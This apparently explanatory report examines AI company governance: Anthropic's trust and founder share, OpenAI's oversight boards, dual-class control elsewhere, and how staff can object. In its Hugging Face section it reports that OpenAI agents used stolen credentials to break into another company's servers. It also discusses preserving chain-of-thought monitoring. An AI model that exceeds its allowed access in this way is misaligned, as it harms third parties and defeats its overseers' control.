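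Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for the newsletter thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Shah's and Cuéllar's backgrounds fit that description. Trustees don't need to know how to assess a model if they can choose directors who will get it assessed properly. But a trustee who can't judge whether a warning is serious has to rely on someone who can, and most of those people work for Anthropic.

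Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the one requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. A Reuters report carried by KSL says Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust, which was created to keep management in check, has therefore made it easier for a manager to help pick nominees for the board. The trust decides who fills its own four seats, but the committee could still influence who fills the rest.

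Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation rather than to the company's board.

### Who can overrule the trust

Under the charter in force before Anthropic's listing, stockholders could change the trust's rights without its agreement if enough of them voted to. From November 2025, one route required 85% of the voting power, and another depended on a vote of 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of claims against the charter. These thresholds applied to the old share structure and may not apply to the new one.

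Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but not with their Class F share alone. Class E shares give employees a vote on special matters like this. The shares pay nothing, and almost all of them go to employees in proportion to the stock each has pledged to charity.

This makes Class E one of the few formal votes that staff have at any frontier AI company. But an early researcher who pledged a large amount of stock would have far more votes than a recent hire with little to give. The biggest donors may care more than most about the public interest, and they won't personally profit from the shares they have pledged. But they also probably include people who have worked with the founders for years, so it is hard to guess whether they would side with the trustees or the chief executive in a disagreement about a dangerous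 model.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their chief executive back. At Anthropic, the founders and enough employee votes could win a similar dispute without anyone resigning. Anthropic's trust is therefore strongest when the founders are divided or the staff agree with it, and weakest when the chief executive is popular and the founders are united, which is roughly the situation that defeated OpenAI's board.

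The trust gains power as the founders leave. The Class F share eventually expires, and the Class E shares expire with it, which ends the coalition that can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but only after the very powerful AI that Anthropic is preparing for has arrived. If he is right, the trust will have the most power after the decisions it was created for have been made.

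After the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, KSL reports. This slows a hostile takeover, but it could also slow the trust in replacing directors, because under Delaware law stockholders can remove directors of such a board only for cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

### Stopping a release against the chief executive's wishes

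Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Friday. On Monday the people responsible for oversight become convinced that it is dangerous, but the chief executive refuses to delay the release.

At OpenAI, the first vote on holding back a model belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who can order the company to do so by majority vote. If Altman complies, the matter is over in a day. If he refuses, the company's own board can overrule or dismiss him. On a safety question, its directors must ignore what the delay would cost investors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on that board. If no one else does, five votes would be enough to overrule or dismiss him.

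If those five votes aren't there, the Foundation's board can remove the company's directors and appoint others. Assuming a simple majority with everyone voting, that takes six of its 11 members. Kolter and Christiano could supply two votes, but the other four would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board and would be voting to remove colleagues they meet all the time. Replacing the company's board therefore takes only one fewer of these shared directors than winning an ordinary vote on it.

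Before Christiano arrived, even that small advantage did not exist. The Foundation had ten directors, so a majority took six. Kolter was the only one not on the company's board, so he would have needed the votes of five of the nine shared directors, and those five could already outvote Altman on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* fairly complains that one more seat was the bare minimum, but that seat made the Foundation's power to replace directors useful when the company's board is split.

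All this could be done in a few days if enough directors were determined. Replacing directors is not one of the events that require 21 days' notice to California. But the directors would probably have to call formal meetings, because Altman sits on both boards and could refuse to sign a written decision, and that would give him time to rally support. If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue to enforce its contract, or California could go to court over the agreement. A judge might issue an emergency order within days, but a full case could last months.

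At Anthropic, the trustees cannot order a halt to a release, though they can refuse their approval if the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise they would first try to persuade the directors. Four of the seven directors could order the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him, at a single meeting. The trust elects exactly four, so all four would have to agree unless one of the other three joined them, and the founders have the decisive vote over who fills those three seats. Mowshowitz adds that one of the trust's own seats is "trickier" than the others. If the trust does not fully control that seat, it could not count on a majority.

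If one of the four refused to act, the trustees could vote to replace that director, which would presumably take three of their five votes. They could decide in an evening, but would need a candidate ready to join the board of a company worth over $1 trillion, take on the legal duties of a director and vote against the chief executive, all before Friday. Unless they already had someone in mind, finding the right person could easily take weeks.

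The founders could meanwhile try to overrule the trust. A stockholder vote at a listed company normally takes weeks to arrange, since the company has to notify its stockholders and send them information. Delaware law also ordinarily requires the directors to approve a charter change before stockholders vote on it, so a board that had already sided with the trustees might refuse. The founders would therefore do better to act while most directors were still on their side, unless the charter lets them bypass the board. The trustees can act faster than the founders, provided they have four reliable directors before the dispute begins.

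OpenAI's arrangement is better at stopping a release quickly, because the safety committee can give an order without replacing anyone. Anthropic's is better if the directors are the problem, because the trustees would not be voting on their own jobs or their colleagues'. Either body could also act after the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so a decision made a week late may still prevent harm. That decision would be too late if the company had published the model's weights or someone had stolen them.

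### Is choosing directors enough?

The most common objection to these bodies is that they never use their power against management. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. This was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, though not over the safety of a product. Kolter has since testified to two formal delays, but he gave few details. A three-day delay with no effect on the business would be much weaker evidence of control than a month's delay to an important product. Nobody pushed back, which could mean that managers respect the committee or that it has asked for little they minded giving.

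Anthropic's trust has less of a public record. It is not known to have removed a director or forced management to change a decision. Its defenders can reply that a trust uses its power by choosing directors. Directors who share the trustees' priorities don't need orders from them, and a chief executive who expects to lose a vote will usually drop the plan before the vote, so a trust that worked perfectly might never have a public dispute.

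This is a good argument, but a trust that approved whatever management wanted would also have no public fights. One way to tell an influential trust from a compliant one is to look at whom it appoints. If appointments are the real source of influence, at least some of the directors should be people whom a management interested mainly in growth would not have chosen. Anthropic's outside directors include Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. They may be excellent, but they would be ordinary choices for the board of any other very large company. The same is true of Vélez and Vince, the bank executives who joined OpenAI's two boards in July.

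Christiano is the clearest exception, since he has spent much of his career working on the risk that advanced AI escapes human control. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that OpenAI may have appointed him for publicity after the Hugging Face hack. Even if it did, his vote on the Foundation's board counts as much as Altman's.

OpenAI could settle part of this argument by publishing the committee's record. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual mission report that its agreement with California requires, when and how the committee has delayed releases or demanded safeguards.

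## How founders keep voting control and how they lose it

Stockholders elect the directors whom a trust or foundation doesn't choose, and they vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. If every share carried one vote, most founders of AI companies would soon be outvoted, because companies issue new shares to pay the enormous expense of training models, and each issue shrinks the fraction that the founders own. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Their stakes are nearly equal, at around 1.4% each. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that such stakes would have given them little say once the company had public shareholders. Founders who want to keep control therefore need shares that carry more votes than other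 stockholders' shares.

### Ten votes a share

Meta and SpaceX both sell shares with one vote each to the public, while insiders hold shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns all the ten-vote shares, and they make up a fraction *s* of the company's shares, the founder has 10*s* ÷ (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. This is a majority when *s* is greater than one eleventh, or about 9.1%.

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. A founder with only ten-vote shares would need to own about 13.5% of a company to have that much power, if every other share carried one vote. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes and 94% of the ten-vote shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

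A founder with a majority of votes can normally replace an unfriendly board, but until then the board can still dismiss the founder as chief executive. But at SpaceX, only holders of the company's ten-vote shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chair, as Wang and Binnie reported in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard professor of corporate law, told them that this was uncommon because companies usually leave the decision to the board. The same shares elect a majority of the directors whatever the other shareholders want, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's directors therefore could not dismiss Musk, even temporarily, the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

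SpaceX's shareholders can't easily sue either. Texas law lets the company block lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock, Mint reports. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, so a 3% stake would have cost about $53 billion. At Tesla, Musk's car company, an investor with nine shares persuaded a court to cancel his pay package, though an appeal later restored it.

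Ten-vote shares normally turn into ordinary shares when sold, so a founder who sells them to spend the money or give it away loses votes. In October 2026 Meta announced a plan that would let Zuckerberg avoid this. Every shareholder would get one new non-voting share for each share they held, and Zuckerberg could then sell up to half of his stake while keeping all his votes. The California State Teachers' Retirement System, a Danish pension group and other investors sued in Delaware, alleging that the directors had approved the plan under undue pressure from Zuckerberg.

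Meta has agreed not to issue the new shares before the case is over. The trial begins on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*, and the delay also holds up a $60 billion sale of stock meant to help pay for AI. Meta abandoned a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify about it. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the new plan with one at the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders ended up in the same Delaware court after trying to add to their control seven years late. The newsletter predicts a different outcome for Meta because Zuckerberg's votes are already in the charter, and it advises other founders to write their control into the charter before going public.

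### Anthropic's Founder LLC

Anthropic added a special share for its founders only late in drafting its prospectus. The Legal 500 compared seven drafts and found that the first confidential one had no such share and left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The single Class F share, added in a later draft, belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

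The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues, and it pays nothing. Ten-vote shares would give the founders a majority only if they kept enough stock, and they have each pledged to give away 80% of theirs. If they held 10% of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else had one vote a share, they would have about 53% of the votes. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would have 2% of the company and about 17% of the votes.

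The Class F share lets the founders give their money away and keep control. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could part with 98% of their stock and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes. The remaining 2% would have been worth about $400 million at the listing price. The founders have sold little so far. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven sold just over 23 million shares in the listing, out of about 1.7 billion.

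Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority directs the whole Class F share. Any four founders can therefore decide a general shareholder vote, even if the other three and every public investor oppose them. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela need two more founders to agree with them, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk don't need anyone else's support.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public vote. For example, if holders of ordinary shares split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes would too, and the proposal would pass with 60%. Public investors, who otherwise cannot win, would in effect decide the matter alone.

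According to The Straits Times, a founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the company can also remove a founder for "cause". As founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority. The table assumes that only the remaining founders count and that all of them vote.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed to direct the Class F share | Possible tie |
|---|---|---|
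| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 2 or fewer | The share starts to expire | – |

If only three founders remained, two people would control more than half the votes in a company worth over $1 trillion. If both Amodeis were among the three, the two of them could decide every general vote. The founders might avoid this by adding members, since The Straits Times mentions "successors" who count towards the minimum of three.

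If membership stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without paying for it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The cancellation therefore comes about a year and a half after the departure that triggers it. The share has no expiry date, so the founders keep control until enough of them leave.

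Control here means choosing the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect, defeating shareholder proposals and blocking takeovers. It doesn't protect Dario Amodei's job, because the four directors whom the trust elects could remove him. It also gives a founder who disagrees with the others a strong reason to stay, because three cautious founders need to persuade only one more to win a vote. If the three resign in protest, the remaining four can carry on without them.

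### Founders who lost their say

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders had realised that donations would never cover the cost of competing with Google, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, control of the board and the chief executive's job. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, wrote to him that they feared one person could gain absolute control over very powerful AI. Musk then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and in February 2018 he left the board.

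OpenAI created its for-profit company the year after Musk left. Because a nonprofit has no shares, he had left with no votes, no board seat and no stake in a business now worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His leverage had come from his funding, and it ended when OpenAI raised money elsewhere, mostly from Microsoft. If he had stayed until there were shares to divide, he would probably have received a large block, though not the majority he was asking for.

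Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity, and had then used it to enrich themselves and their investors. While the case was pending, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, which left open whether anyone had broken a promise to him. The outcome showed that a founder who believes others have betrayed the mission can't wait years to see how the company turns out before going to court.

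Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and stayed on after selling it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google's promises in return included an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. The founders then spent years trying to turn these promises into a legal structure. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, so one of their ideas was to use a type of company that has no shareholders and is used by British charities.

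The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021 and that Hassabis told staff the attempt was over. It failed because Google owned DeepMind's shares, research and computers, and DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have had to start again without those assets. Google's own founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were in a much stronger position because they had kept a majority of the company's votes through shares that carried ten votes each.

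In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, which gave him far more people and computing power than an independent DeepMind would probably have had. But he held that position as a manager, and his superiors could remove him. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the announcement. He may well have changed his mind since 2014, but a founder with a blocking vote could have kept the old rule if he still believed in it.

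Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people, mostly researchers from leading laboratories. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within a day of each other in February 2026, by which time half of the founders had gone, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Both posted friendly farewells, but Musk gave the impression that he had pushed them out.

Nobody has shown that these departures were about safety or about what xAI was building. Researchers with such records can raise money for their own companies, and xAI had just become part of SpaceX, which is a natural time to leave. But the departures do show that the title of founder gives little power by itself. Wu and Ba could not outvote Musk, so anyone in their position who disagreed with him could only try to persuade him or leave. At Anthropic, all seven members of Founder LLC were still there five years after starting the company. Equal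 votes may have helped, but it probably mattered more that they had chosen one another after leaving OpenAI together.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Voting control protects founders from other shareholders, but a government can pressure a company without owning shares. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses.

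Dario Amodei refused. He argued that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials replied that they didn't intend to do either, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The second point has some force, because voters can remove a president but not the members of Founder LLC. But Anthropic wasn't trying to stop the military from buying such a system elsewhere, and a company can ordinarily choose what it sells.

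The government went beyond cancelling the contract. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let a hostile power sabotage military systems. The label put Anthropic's sales to other companies at risk, because military contractors would have to keep Claude out of their defence work. Officials had also threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February.

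Anthropic sued in March, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate challenge under a different procurement law, denied Anthropic the same temporary relief. On 27 August the San Francisco court ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling could not make the military want to buy from Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic's prospectus still listed the conflict among its risks, Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) reported.

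This episode is weak evidence that founder control works, because the Class F share didn't exist yet and the founders faced no investor revolt that it might have defeated. The refusal also didn't turn out to be ruinous. The whole contract was worth at most about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, and the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The founders deserve credit for refusing in February, when they couldn't know that things would go so well. But nobody has yet seen them hold out against a government that could actually shut the business down, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips.

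### For and against founder control

The best argument for founder votes is that they protect directors from shareholder campaigns after a listing. Suppose Anthropic's directors turn down a product that would earn billions because they think it is unsafe. At an ordinary public company, an activist fund could buy some shares and campaign to replace them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower because of the company's public-benefit duties, particularly if something like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to them. Those investors can sell their Anthropic shares, but they can't win a vote to replace the directors.

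Anthropic's prospectus gives examples of restraint. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and chose not to build image and video generators, partly to save computing power for safety research. It did both before the founders had their special share. These choices are evidence of what the founders want, but they don't show whether the founders needed 50.1% of the votes to get it.

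Commercial pressure comes from spending commitments as well as shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Four founders could vote down any investor who complained about a long pause in releases, but the company would still have to pay its suppliers. The founders may have given up more freedom through these commitments than the Class F share protects.

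One argument against founder control is that the founders may be the danger. Musk once made this argument about Tesla, saying he wanted enough control to steer the company but that others should still be able to remove him if he lost his mind. At SpaceX, the other shareholders have no such power. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint that SpaceX was closing off every way for shareholders to have any influence.

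Shareholders sometimes want more caution than the founder does. For years, activist investors tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times. Meta's share structure gave Zuckerberg enough votes to ignore these investors, and it would also have protected him if he had been the more cautious one.

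Investors keep buying shares in companies that have more than one class of stock. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had such a structure, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. This doesn't prove that founder control makes companies better. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes, so a company's success may explain its share structure, not result from it. Returns also don't measure harm to people who own no stock.

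Whitehead describes how large pension funds want limits on how long founders can keep extra votes. An expiry date would help against a founder who becomes reckless or stays too long. At Meta or SpaceX, it would give control to whoever owned the shares by then, and those investors might care about children's safety or might want faster releases. An expiry date would be less risky at Anthropic, where the trust would still choose most of the board. It would also remove the founders' extra votes from any later takeover fight. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the present structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

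## Raising objections inside the company

An employee without a founder's votes or a board seat can tell someone in charge that a decision is wrong. This is the easiest way to influence an AI company and probably the most common, although outsiders rarely hear about the objections that succeed. But the person in charge can agree that the problem is serious and go ahead anyway.

### From a manager to the board

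Most objections go first to the employee's manager, who can order another test or rewrite part of a training plan the same day. But managers have deadlines, and if each one passes on a slightly milder version of the objection, a serious warning may reach the chief executive as a minor worry.

A technical concern can also go to the group that advises the company's leaders on safety, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares the published safety policies of twelve companies, reports that Google DeepMind has several such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. Under the May 2025 policy it covers, Anthropic had no standing committee of this kind. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer instead asked for feedback on their conclusions.

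An employee who suspects that the company is breaking its own rules can report it under a formal policy for raising concerns. The report creates a record, which may matter if the company later punishes the employee. An anonymous channel gives some further protection, but if only six people know about a failed test on an unreleased model, the company can tell that one of them reported it.

The last internal route for an objection is the board. At OpenAI a concern can reach the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the board received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. That policy named no board risk committee, but the board now has one. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". A director can put a complaint to the chief executive without risking a salary, but must usually rely on management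 to find out whether it is true.

Formal policies are most useful when someone has broken a rule. Many of the most important disagreements at AI companies are about decisions that break no rule, such as whether to adopt a model design that is more capable but harder to monitor. An employee who objects to such a decision has no violation to report, so they have to persuade someone to change it.

### What the companies promise in writing

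Anthropic made the most detailed promises of the three in its safety policy. Staff could report suspected violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about that officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors. The company promised to protect those who made reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblowing policy in its safety framework but made no promise there against retaliation. Google DeepMind left the subject out of its framework.

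Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic at 90% for "speak-up culture", OpenAI at 25% and Google DeepMind at 0%. They looked for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees speak up when the company breaks its policy. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the subject, 25% means it gives sparse detail, and 90% means it covers the subject comprehensively. One researcher scored all the companies on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency.

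Six of the twelve companies scored zero. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, tied with Anthropic at 90%, but the researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, had helped write G42's policy. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%.

All these scores are for written promises. The same study reports that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document describing a model's capabilities and risks, even though the company had committed to sharing its test results. xAI's 75% score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat a worried engineer.

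The low scores can also be misleading, because the study counted only safety frameworks. OpenAI has a separate published Raising Concerns Policy, which offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Google forbids retaliation in its company-wide code of conduct. The companies' promises therefore differ less than their scores suggest, although Google's code doesn't specify who will judge a DeepMind researcher's complaint about a dangerous model.

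The criterion also leaves out how soon a company must respond. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to send monthly updates to anyone who reports a catastrophic risk through their anonymous internal channel.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented dispute over speaking up at OpenAI grew out of the Hugging Face break-in that the company disclosed in July 2026. Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

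OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigate the incident. Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of another nonprofit, Redwood Research. OpenAI at first gave them two days in its offices and later invited them back, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had far too much material to read themselves and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

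As an outside group with six days and unreliable tools, METR needed help from people who knew where to look. OpenAI made Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, METR's main technical contact. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Hindustan Times, describes disagreement inside the company about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access.

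METR published a detailed report in late August, which the Journal credits with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. Korbak's objections do not seem to have won METR unlimited access, but his work with the investigators may have had more effect than any internal memo could have.

### Three dismissals

Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, also worried about losing the ability to monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can catch misbehaviour by reading this "chain of thought". Before joining OpenAI, the three had worked with people from several companies on a paper that argued for preserving this form of monitoring. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

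Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He also says he got OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt, and removed the company's secrets, before sharing it with him.

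On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the story "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.

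About a week later, around 1 October, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026) that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking anything to The Information and said the article had damaged their work on limits that companies could share. They also said OpenAI had been making up its rules for working with outside investigators as it went along, because it had never dealt with an incident like the break-in.

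OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the company had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying they generally kept employment matters private.

| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
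|---|---|---|
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their jobs, and senior people knew about it | They mishandled sensitive information |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
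| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak blames his warnings about monitoring; Balesni says they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | A breach of trust, unrelated to safety concerns |

Both sides agree that Korbak was METR's contact and that Signal was used. The public evidence doesn't show whether anyone passed on a secret. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had supposedly mishandled.

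OpenAI had a leak to investigate and also questioned other employees, which makes it less likely that the company invented the inquiry to get rid of three critics. The disappearing messages also gave it a legitimate reason to worry, because once they were gone, the company couldn't check what its staff had shared with an outsider and the staff couldn't prove they had shared nothing secret.

Wang's dismissal is the hardest to understand. According to Financial Express, she wrote that OpenAI told her she was being dismissed for accessing the executive's inbox. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have had another reason, but it has not publicly given one.

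Both accounts may be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that colleagues often broke, and managers may have been less forgiving because these three had been pressing them about monitoring and outside access. The best way to check would be to compare their treatment with that of other employees who discussed work on Signal, but only OpenAI has those records.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

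In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, over an alleged leak. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. He said he sent the memo to some of the directors after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him an official warning for doing so.

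He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing a sensitive detail. By his account, when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for very advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He said the company told him it was dismissing him, and not just giving him a warning, because of the security memo. OpenAI later told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

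In both Aschenbrenner's case and the 2026 case, a safety researcher took a concern to a director and shared a document with outsiders after removing what he considered secret. OpenAI then dismissed him and denied that his concerns were the reason. But Aschenbrenner wanted the company to guard its secrets more closely, while Korbak and Balesni wanted outsiders to see more, so if OpenAI was punishing dissent, it was not punishing only one opinion.

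Aschenbrenner's claim of retaliation is also more specific than Korbak's. He says the company named his memo as a reason, whereas Korbak infers the motive from the timing and the lack of any other explanation. Neither man has published a document that proves his version.

After OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays on the future of AI and started an investment fund. But he could no longer raise a security problem with OpenAI's directors as an employee who had seen it firsthand.

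### An outsider whom staff may talk to

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a company's systems and staff similar to an employee's. Earlier outside testing mostly examined the models themselves. OpenAI, for example, listed METR and Apollo Research among the groups that had tested its o3 model in its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, and said outside assessors had worked on early and final versions. Testers who only receive a model may never meet an engineer who is worried about how the company trained it.

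*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research from other fields suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. It also warns that employees may censor themselves. An outside reviewer is therefore useful to a worried employee only if the company allows them to talk and the employee believes they won't suffer for it later.

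Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October, two weeks after OpenAI's dismissals. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR doesn't need permission to publish, but Anthropic can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

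Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. Groups in the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Groups in the middle tier can publish without permission.

Anthropic told staff not to discuss "model architectures" with METR because of the high risk of leaks, the Journal reported. This is a serious gap, since architecture was what worried Balesni at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who thought a new design would make models impossible to monitor could presumably show METR the results of monitoring tests, but could not explain the design that caused them.

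On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Korbak and his colleagues had written in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. The agreement with METR is evidence against this, but their other fear, of narrower access, seems more justified.

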